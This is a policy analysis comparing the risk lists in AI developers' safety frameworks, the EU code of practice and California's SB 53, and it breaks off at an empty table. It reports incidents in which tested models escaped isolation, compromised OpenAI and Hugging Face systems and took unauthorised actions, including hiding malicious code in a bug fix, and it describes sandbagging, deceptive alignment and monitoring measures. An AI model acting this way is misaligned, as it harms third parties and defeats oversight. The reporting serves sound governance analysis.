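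Some research categories can change how OpenAI handles a tracked risk, even though they do not block a release on their own. If a model reaches the high threshold in a tracked category and also has long-range autonomy, OpenAI may respond with a report on safeguards against misalignment. If a model sandbags, OpenAI would find a way around this or assume a conservative upper bound for its true ability. Nuclear and radiological capabilities have no such link to a tracked category. OpenAI addresses them through a research programme and its ordinary practice of training models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and testing whether they do.

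OpenAI gives persuasion an even lower status. It continues to study persuasion, but made no promise under the framework to develop a threat model for it or to reconsider its status.

### Google DeepMind goes the other way

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework, published in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind also expanded its section on misalignment to cover models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

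Google DeepMind had addressed misalignment in some form before version 3.0. The first version, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. In February 2025 Google DeepMind replaced the autonomy domain with an exploratory approach to deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The approach used levels of "instrumental reasoning", roughly the ability to plan around human oversight. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind built on this approach and gave more attention to models it uses internally for AI research. METR's December 2025 count already includes both domains.

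Google DeepMind attributed the manipulation threshold to its own research on how generative AI manipulates people. That explanation is credible, since its researchers had published on the subject in 2024, but it is incomplete. OpenAI had access to much the same science and made the opposite decision in the same year that Google DeepMind added the threshold. Both companies reserve their frameworks for severe harm, so they seem to disagree about whether manipulation can cause harm that severe, and no published experiment settles that.

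The EU code of practice plausibly explains the timing. It requires companies to assess manipulation and loss of control, and it came out in July 2025, two months before version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. The code gave Google DeepMind a reason to assess manipulation, but it does not explain why the company did so in this framework, since a company can meet its legal duties in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI signed the code too, as Google did, but did not restore persuasion to its voluntary framework. The research and the code may both have played a part. The Future of Life Institute has criticized Google DeepMind for having no formal method for choosing domains, and such a method would have left a record of why it added manipulation.

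### Anthropic's list before the rewrite

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The first had a threshold for autonomous replication. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced this to a checkpoint, which triggers further testing but does not automatically require safeguards, and added a threshold for AI research and development. It explained that it had set the earlier threshold as a stopgap while still working out what the threats were. A critic objected in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that the new policy did not mention scheming, control or self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of its developer's systems.

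Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025 and had two thresholds for CBRN weapons and two for automated AI research. Cyber operations were still only a capability to investigate, and Anthropic thought that defensive uses might make stronger safeguards unnecessary. It promised to continue its assessments and aimed to settle the thresholds and safeguards in a future version. Anthropic mentioned persuasion only in a footnote, describing it as "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments".

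Anthropic did describe how it arrived at these priorities. It commissioned research reports and consulted forecasters, outside experts and other companies in the Frontier Model Forum. The description does not include what those consulted said or which risks they would have added.

### Cyber, nuclear and radiological risks leave Anthropic's policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released on 24 February 2026, has no threshold for cyber operations and no longer lists them as under investigation. It replaced CBRN weapons with chemical and biological weapons, which removed the thresholds for nuclear and radiological weapons. It also added a threshold for sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets, which partly addresses the criticism of 2024. With these changes, seven of the twelve companies in METR's comparison cover loss of control, and the number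 that cover cyber offence falls from ten to nine.

None of this changed in version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. It has four thresholds:

- **Non-novel chemical and biological weapons:** a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain and use such weapons, with serious potential for catastrophe.
- **Novel chemical and biological weapons:** a model can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.
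- **Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings:** a model has enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly carry out sabotage and make a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research and development:** a model can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI.

Anthropic's thresholds can still cover cyber and nuclear risks indirectly. A misaligned model might exploit a security flaw, and "weapons development" could include nuclear weapons. But Anthropic currently evaluates only AI research under the last threshold, and no threshold covers a person using a model to attack a power grid.

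Anthropic's published reasons for the rewrite concern a different issue, which it described as a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could not deploy a model that crossed a threshold until it had matching safeguards in place. Since version 3.0, it has separated what it plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations on its own.

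In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) added three difficulties. First, models had entered a "zone of ambiguity", where they passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but nobody could show that they were dangerous. Even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that higher thresholds would require, such as protecting model weights against the most capable states. Anthropic said that defining those safeguards loosely would have made compliance easy but undermined the policy's purpose.

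Anthropic cites competition as its reason for weakening the requirements attached to a threshold, but competition does not explain why it shortened its list of risks. Once the industry-wide column contained recommendations that Anthropic did not have to follow alone, an entry for cyber or nuclear weapons would have been less of a burden than before, but Anthropic removed those entries. Neither the announcement nor the changelog gives a specific reason for removing them, and the changelog describes version 3.0 only as a comprehensive rewrite.

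The nearest thing to a reason is in an appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February under the new policy. Anthropic argues there that close attention to a few risks produces better safeguards than a thin analysis of many. It ranks threats by four considerations:

- how much damage they could do and how likely that is
- whether AI clearly adds to the danger from other technologies
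- whether the scenario survives comparison with history
- other factors, such as whether work on one threat helps with others and how much warning there would be

Anthropic gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that.

Cyber offence might rank too low on these criteria because cyber attacks are common but none has yet killed people on the scale of a pandemic. Nuclear terrorism might rank too low because it has never happened and the obstacles that OpenAI and Meta describe also apply to Anthropic's models. These are inferences, because Anthropic applies the criteria to the four threats it selected and does not show the calculation for those it left out. The historical test is also risky for a technology whose developers expect it to break historical patterns, so the test relies heavily on its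 exception for specific reasons.

Legal requirements may have made a shorter list easier to accept, though they were probably not the direct reason for shortening it. Anthropic writes that its policy is not designed to be comprehensive and that separate documents will cover any legal requirements that go further. A risk that Anthropic must assess by law therefore no longer needs to be in the voluntary policy.

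### The risk without a threshold

Within two months of removing cyber from its list of risks, Anthropic held back its best model largely because of its cyber abilities. In April 2026 it built Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model until then, and did not make it generally available. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributed this decision to a large increase in capabilities. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, says more specifically that tests had found a leap in offensive cyber ability, and that Anthropic therefore gave the model to selected organisations to secure critical software.

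In the same commentary, the blogger examines Anthropic's second Risk Report, from August. The report has no chapter, rating or threshold for cyber offence, yet the blogger considers cyber offence "the single heaviest driver of change in the whole document". In late July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had run one cyber challenge 122 times on several models, with normal safeguards off and internet access on. In ten of the runs, the models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real targets, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix. Mainly in response to these incidents, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", although it thought its formal arguments probably still supported the lower rating.

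Here evidence about cyber ability did change Anthropic's assessment, but Anthropic had to consider it under the heading of misalignment. That heading suits cases where the model itself misbehaves, but works less well when a model obediently helps a criminal. Cyber ability also shaped Anthropic's defences against distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that Anthropic judges such an attack partly by whether the rival's model improves at coding, biology or cyber offence.

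Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), calls it "odd, even now, to exclude cyber risks from the core threat models". He understands the argument that cyber attacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks that in practice Anthropic has to deal with them. He also worries more broadly that a company will concentrate on the threats it has picked and neglect the others. Anthropic could fairly reply that it tested for cyber risks, restricted access and wrote about them at length. But it did so at its own discretion, which weakens the reply. If it had released Mythos Preview to everyone, nobody could have shown that it had broken its scaling policy by ignoring a cyber threshold.

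A developer can list a risk and still fail to apply its safeguards. Anthropic has a threshold and a detailed set of safeguards for biological weapons. But according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, from May 2025 to April 2026 the company ran all traffic from its human-feedback contractors, about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. The setting that disabled the classifiers also stopped them from logging anything suspicious. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

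### Thresholds that move while the list stays the same

Anthropic also changed the thresholds it kept. In version 3.0, a model reached the automated research threshold once it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.4 has two ways to reach the threshold. The first is that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that AI progress runs at double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, plausibly because of automation, and is likely to accelerate further.

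Anthropic added that a steady overall pace would not count, even if only AI tools kept it from falling. Its reason is that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it admits has been difficult to define. The new definition is more exact, but it now clearly excludes some situations that a reader of version 3.0 might have thought alarming.

Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold for novel weapons if it could significantly help a team seeking a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. Since May 2026 the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, which lowers the threshold, but the model must be able to replace scarce experts, which raises it. Mowshowitz accepts expert replacement as a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path. He expects a company whose model technically crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way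 to change the threshold or find another way around it. He thinks companies should honour a threshold even when they believe a particular case should not count, because that is the purpose of a commitment.

Models were getting closer to these levels at the time, which fits both his suspicion and Anthropic's explanation that thresholds written in advance turn out to be vague once a real model approaches them. Outsiders can see each revision in the changelog, but they have no such record for the removal of cyber.

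### OpenAI's statement of August 2026

OpenAI had kept cyber offence as a tracked category. According to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, in the summer of 2026 models being tested for cyber ability with reduced safeguards got past the controls isolating them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. Under version 2, a model is critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal.

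Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

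OpenAI added measures where it thought the framework fell short. It now requires stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model. For models above a certain level of ability, it monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

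None of these measures adds a risk to the list. The relevant domain was already on it, and OpenAI had warned in version 2 that a model with cyber skills and long-range autonomy might bypass sandboxes and monitoring. But OpenAI required safeguards against misalignment only for large-scale internal deployment, so the requirement did not cover the models that reached Hugging Face, which were undergoing evaluation. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

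An incident and new test results clearly best explain this change, because OpenAI names both and acted within weeks. That is true of no other change by the three companies. Competition would have discouraged this change, since the pauses delayed OpenAI's research and cost it a lot of money.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic held back a model over its cyber abilities, though only OpenAI had a cyber threshold. The threshold did not make OpenAI more cautious than Anthropic in any way that an outsider could measure, but it did give outsiders a published rule to compare with the company's conduct. Under version 2, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, some Astra training continued in environments that met the new security requirements, while many other workloads stayed paused. Outsiders can dispute whether this amounted to a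 halt, particularly because OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was critical.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was the first model to meet the critical cyber threshold. *Path to Astra*, which reported this, still linked to the framework of April 2025. In that framework, OpenAI had said it expected, but did not promise, to update the document again before any of its models reached a critical level. Astra appears to have reached that level before OpenAI made the update.

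Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

OpenAI appears not to have published version 3 of its framework by early December. On 18 November it issued *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards in research, internal deployment and external deployment. Organising the document by stage of development follows the lesson of the summer, that a model can do damage long before its release, but the document does not provide a new list of risk domains. Until OpenAI replaces version 2, nuclear weapons remain a research category and persuasion remains outside the framework.

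## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

People outside the companies drew up the list of risks in the EU code of practice. Every company that signs the safety chapter must assess four named risks and then search for others itself. One of the four is harmful manipulation, which is much the same as persuasion, a risk OpenAI had dropped from its own framework.

### What the AI Act requires and what signing does

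Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. All providers must document their models and have a copyright policy. Under Article 55, providers of the most advanced models must also assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The Act defines these as risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale across the businesses that build on a model and their users. The impact can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

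The Act's test for an advanced model is nearly the same as the one in the Seoul commitments, but companies have less freedom in applying it. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company must notify the AI Office when a model meets the legal condition, which includes a threshold for training compute. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can also designate models itself.

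The code offers companies a way to meet these duties. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories a smaller administrative burden and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

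The final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties and must show by other means that it meets them. However, it does not commit to covering the four risks the code names, because the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions no particular weapon or capability.

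### The four risks that signatories must always assess

The chapter calls these the "specified systemic risks":

- **CBRN:** a model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and models that create or improve other models.
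- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large, sophisticated cyber attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

These four cover half of the eight risks in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, twice the share that Amazon's framework covers. The report and the code are not fully independent, since Yoshua Bengio led the report and also chaired one of the code's working groups.

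For each of the four risks, a signatory develops scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model and estimates the harm's probability and severity. In most cases it must also have independent evaluators test the model. The signatory sets measurable levels of risk, or "tiers", based at least partly on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than the current model has reached. The signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin.

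A company cannot satisfy the code by naming a risk and promising to research it, as OpenAI does with nuclear weapons in its framework. Microsoft's 2026 framework has no levels for manipulation or loss of control, so the company would need to set them elsewhere.

Signatories still choose where to set the tiers and what counts as acceptable. The second draft of the code would have required tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". Oliver and colleagues removed this requirement in the third draft because it contradicted signatories' freedom to define tiers differently. Two companies can therefore assess the same risk but set very different limits, as OpenAI and Amazon do for automated AI research. An estimate can also be just a label, such as "moderate".

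### How a signatory searches for other risks

Measure 2.1 of the safety chapter sets out a search that every signatory must carry out in addition to assessing the four:

1. **Compile a list.** The company lists risks that could arise from its model and could be systemic. It starts from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must take account of research, incidents and near misses, information about similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel.
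2. **Analyse each risk.** The company considers the nature of the risk and its possible sources. The chapter lists 37 sources, such as a model's ability to evade oversight, discriminatory bias and the number of users.
3. **Decide which risks are systemic.** Each risk that the company identifies at this point goes through scenarios, testing and a decision on acceptability, as the four specified risks do.

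The chapter gives examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile the list, which would make it hard for a company to claim that it had never considered one of them. The examples include major accidents, public mental health, privacy, non-discrimination, the environment, democratic processes, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

The company has the most discretion at the third step. Samwald and colleagues list three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, which follow the Act's definition, and six contributing ones, such as speed and irreversibility. They do not say how much evidence a company needs before it concludes that a risk has the essential characteristics. When in doubt, signatories should interpret these lists in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm.

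Signatories also recognise the precautionary principle, particularly where the scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. This fits poorly with Cohere's practice of leaving out risks because the research on them is immature. Cohere has signed the code, so if it provides a model with systemic risk, it must assess loss of control and CBRN risks even if it considers the research immature.

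Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report that describes how it searched for risks and justifies its account of the ones it found. The chapter does not explicitly require signatories to give a reason for each risk they considered and rejected, but they must keep track of their "key decisions", which the AI Office can ask to see. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

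### An example: discrimination in hiring

Suppose that 2,000 employers use recruitment tools built on the same model, and each receives 50 applications a year from members of an ethnic minority. The tools put forward 18% of minority applicants for interview and 20% of other applicants, although the two groups are equally qualified. Each employer therefore interviews nine minority applicants a year instead of ten. No employer would notice, because chance alone typically moves that number by about three. Across all the employers, 2,000 minority applicants a year miss out on an interview.

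The company that provides the model begins its search by putting non-discrimination on the list, because it is among the chapter's examples. It also finds several of the listed sources, including discriminatory bias, a large number of users and a lack of explainability. Then it considers the three essential characteristics.

| Essential characteristic | Reason to think the risk has it | Reason to think it does not |
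|---|---|---|
| Specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models | Employers hand over more of the decision because the model can read applications and hold interviews | Weaker models and simple scoring formulas also discriminate |
| Significant impact on the EU market | The harm affects a fundamental right, and hiring is only one use of the model | 2,000 interviews are few in a labour market of the EU's size |
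| Can spread at scale across the value chain | Every tool built on the model can inherit the bias | Each toolmaker can test for bias and correct it |

The first row is the hardest to settle. If "specific" means that only advanced models can cause the harm, discrimination doesn't qualify, but neither do cyber attacks and manipulation, which people carried out long before AI. Since the drafters included both, they presumably meant something looser, such as a danger that advanced capabilities make considerably worse. The company would then have to ask whether a more capable model discriminates more. It could conclude in good faith that the model discriminates more, because employers would rely on it for more decisions, or that it discriminates less, because its judgments are more accurate.

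If the company decides that the risk is systemic, it must test for it, set criteria for an acceptable level and hold back the model if the risk is too high. For risks outside the four, the chapter allows criteria other than tiers, such as a maximum gap between the rates at which different groups reach an interview. If the company decides that the risk is not systemic, the chapter requires no further work on it. The company therefore has an incentive to classify borderline risks as not systemic, and only the AI Office can check its reasoning.

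### How discrimination left the main list

The drafters published three drafts before the final text, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, the first draft named six types of systemic risk: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination.

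By March 2025 the compulsory list had the same four risks as today. Automated AI research had become part of the loss-of-control category, so signatories still had to consider it. Discrimination had moved to a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration", along with privacy, child sexual abuse material, intimate imagery and threats to democratic processes.

It is hard to establish who wanted the shorter list. The drafters received 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. They also held workshops for model providers and met with member states and members of the European Parliament. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), for example, commented on the systemic risks in the first draft. But the third draft attributes its changes to "stakeholder feedback" without identifying who asked for what. Companies had a motive and an opportunity to ask for a shorter list, but that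 doesn't show that they caused the change.

Oliver and colleagues gave two reasons for the shorter list. They wanted to concentrate on risks specific to the most advanced models. They also thought that some of the removed risks were serious but that other laws dealt with them better, citing the AI Act's own rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

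The second reason is partly convincing, because the employer and the toolmaker know how a hiring system works in practice and the provider of the underlying model may not. Amendments to the AI Act also ban systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). But the same amendments postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, to December 2027, so one of the laws that the drafters relied on is not yet fully in operation.

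*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an analysis of ChatGPT by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface. She considers the Digital Services Act the main law for risks that arise from ChatGPT's design and use, such as those to elections and fundamental rights. That law does not regulate how companies build or train models, so she concludes that neither it nor the AI Act can replace the other.

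The drafters partly made up for shortening the code's own list of risks by requiring companies to search more thoroughly for others. Under the third draft, a company had to add another risk only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose it. The final text requires every signatory to compile and analyse a list of possible risks. The drafters also added public mental health, economic security and concentration of power to the code's examples of such risks.

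The drafters also rewrote the compulsory risks. In the third draft, they defined manipulation by its effect on people's decisions, explicitly included large-scale fraud, and told companies to assume the risk existed unless they could rule it out without reasonable doubt. The final definition covers beliefs as well as behaviour, but the drafters removed the mention of fraud and the instruction to assume the risk existed.

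The drafting history gives mixed evidence of a selection effect. Independent drafters required companies to address manipulation although most companies had left it out, which suggests that the companies had their own reasons for omitting it. The drafters decided against requiring companies to address discrimination, which most companies also omit, and this is evidence against a selection effect. However, the drafters had heard from the companies first, so their judgment was not entirely independent of the companies' preferences.

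### Who signed, and who signed only part

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign the code. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21, with xAI mentioned separately. Accexible had been on an earlier version of the Commission's list but was no longer there, and the page didn't explain why.

Six of the twelve companies with a published framework are on the list of signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Counting xAI, seven have signed the safety chapter. The other five, G42, Magic, Meta, Naver and NVIDIA, have not signed. Mistral AI, which had signed the Seoul commitments without publishing a framework, has signed the code. If it provides a model with systemic risk, it must therefore write a framework and send it to the AI Office, though it may not have to publish the framework.

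Many of the other signatories are smaller developers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not develop a model with systemic risk, and does not intend to, can choose whether to sign the safety chapter. A small company's signature on the code therefore does not prove that it assesses the four risks.

xAI gave its reasons for signing only the safety chapter. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes the company's view that the code's other parts are "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that its copyright provisions are "clearly over-reach". xAI must still meet the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright by other means. Because it could sign the chapters separately, it took on all four risks despite its objections to the rest.

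Meta's refusal to sign the code has more effect on which risks a company assesses. The large American developers that signed have committed to assessing manipulation, which Meta's own framework omits. The Act still requires Meta to assess systemic risks, and the AI Office could decide that manipulation is one of them. Meta could dispute that decision because, unlike the signatories, it has not already agreed to assess manipulation.

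### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models during the rules' first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order changes and restrict access to the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

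The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked what access developers give to outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

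In October, Virkkunen revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report, linked the requests to the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked for more information in November, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

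Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, and the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The code goes further than the Act because signatories also promise to assess systemic risks during development. But the AI Office enforces the Act, and it is unclear how much it could do if a signatory broke a promise that goes beyond the law.

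Critics think enforcement is too weak. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said it was "not on the level" he would like. An open letter in November, whose supporters include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, objected that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and called for the EU to be able to verify those declarations. The AI Office has few people for such work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its evaluation unit at 36 people in July, and Uuk cites about 40 people in its AI safety unit in the autumn.

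The Commission's disclosures about its requests do not show that it has challenged a company for leaving a risk off its list. The topics it has described, such as stolen models, break-ins and monitoring, mostly concern cyber offence and loss of control, which signatories must assess anyway. The Commission also has not announced that any signatory has identified a systemic risk beyond the four they must assess. A company could have done so in a Model Report that only the AI Office has read, so companies' published compliance documents are the best available evidence.

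## What companies list when the law sets the risks

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a voluntary safety framework and a compliance framework, which is written to meet the company's duties under California law and the EU code. Both documents cover the same models and draw on the same staff and scientific knowledge, so comparing them shows fairly clearly how a company's list of risks changes when someone else decides what belongs on it.

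### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a minimum size for a catastrophe. A model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

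- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or done something in that way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The cyber entry is narrow because it covers only attacks that a model carries out without human oversight. If a gang uses a model to write malware but directs the attack on a hospital network itself, the attack seems to fall outside the definition, regardless of how many patients die. The same amount of help with a nerve agent would fall inside it, because the weapons entry covers assistance. The EU code does cover models that enable other people's cyberattacks.

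The list does not include manipulation. The law expressly includes theft by false pretence, which an unsupervised model would commit if it ran romance scams. If the model took $50,000 from each of 25,000 people, the loss would be $1.25 billion, but it is unclear whether 25,000 separate deceptions count as a single incident. The definition would not cover a government using a model to swing an election. The list also omits discrimination and automated AI research, although OpenAI and Anthropic both have a threshold for automated research in their voluntary frameworks.

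The law also excludes risks from information that anyone could find in "substantially similar form" outside a foundation model. The developer is the first to judge whether this exclusion applies. It is sensible for a fact in a textbook but harder to apply when every step towards a weapon is in some published paper and only the model has put the steps in order.

Legislators changed the definition of catastrophic risk as the bill progressed. An earlier draft set the threshold at 100 deaths, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. According to a later Assembly analysis, amendments merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into it and added exemptions for public information, lawful federal activity and losses in share value.

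The list may also be slow to change. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This review gives the law a regular way to keep up with growth in computing power, but it does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the law has no routine for adding new kinds of harm.

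New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar pattern. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It found that all the American bills cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human control, and most also cover loss of control. Their thresholds range from 50 to 100 deaths and are usually $1 billion for damage. None covers the societal risks, such as large-scale manipulation, that the EU includes.

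### What California leaves to the developer

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten matters, including its thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, its response to incidents, and risks from its internal use of a model.

The law does not specify where a threshold should be, which tests a developer should run or what must happen when a model crosses the threshold. According to the California State Assembly analysis of the earlier draft, the bill did not "prescribe any particular standards" for these plans. In the final version, the developer must describe its approach to third-party assessment and disclose how far outsiders took part, but it does not have to hire outside assessors.

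Nevertheless, SB 53 gives a framework more force than the Seoul commitments do. The developer must comply with what it has written, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. This has the side effect of rewarding vague drafting. A company takes on much less legal risk by promising to consider "appropriate" measures than by promising to stop at a precise threshold, because it can break the law by continuing past that threshold.

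Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the general design in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that the state should let companies design their own practices and then check their claims, because companies hold much of the relevant expertise and AI changes too quickly for legislators to set the details. They think California still has to settle several questions, including how detailed a framework must be. They also say the state will need to respond to AI that fully automates AI research, which is the main risk that companies track voluntarily and SB 53 does not list.

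### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework has not tracked persuasion since April 2025. On 28 May 2026 the company published a second document explaining how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU code. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These are the EU code's four risks, and OpenAI also took some of the wording from the laws. For example, it follows California's definition by including, under loss of control, autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The code also requires signatories to search for other systemic risks. OpenAI describes a process for this that draws on its own research, outside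 experts and governments, but its public list contains only the four risks the code already required.

The law sets a much lower threshold for severe risk than OpenAI does. As described in the governance framework, the legal definition includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the Preparedness Framework uses thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's voluntary threshold is therefore at least 20 times higher for deaths and 100 times higher for losses. The California law also counts serious injuries, which OpenAI's description leaves out, but OpenAI presents that description as an example and not as a complete definition.

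OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for three of the four risks. A model at Tier 1 adds little to what people can already do, so the upper two tiers matter most.

| Risk | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Limits of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
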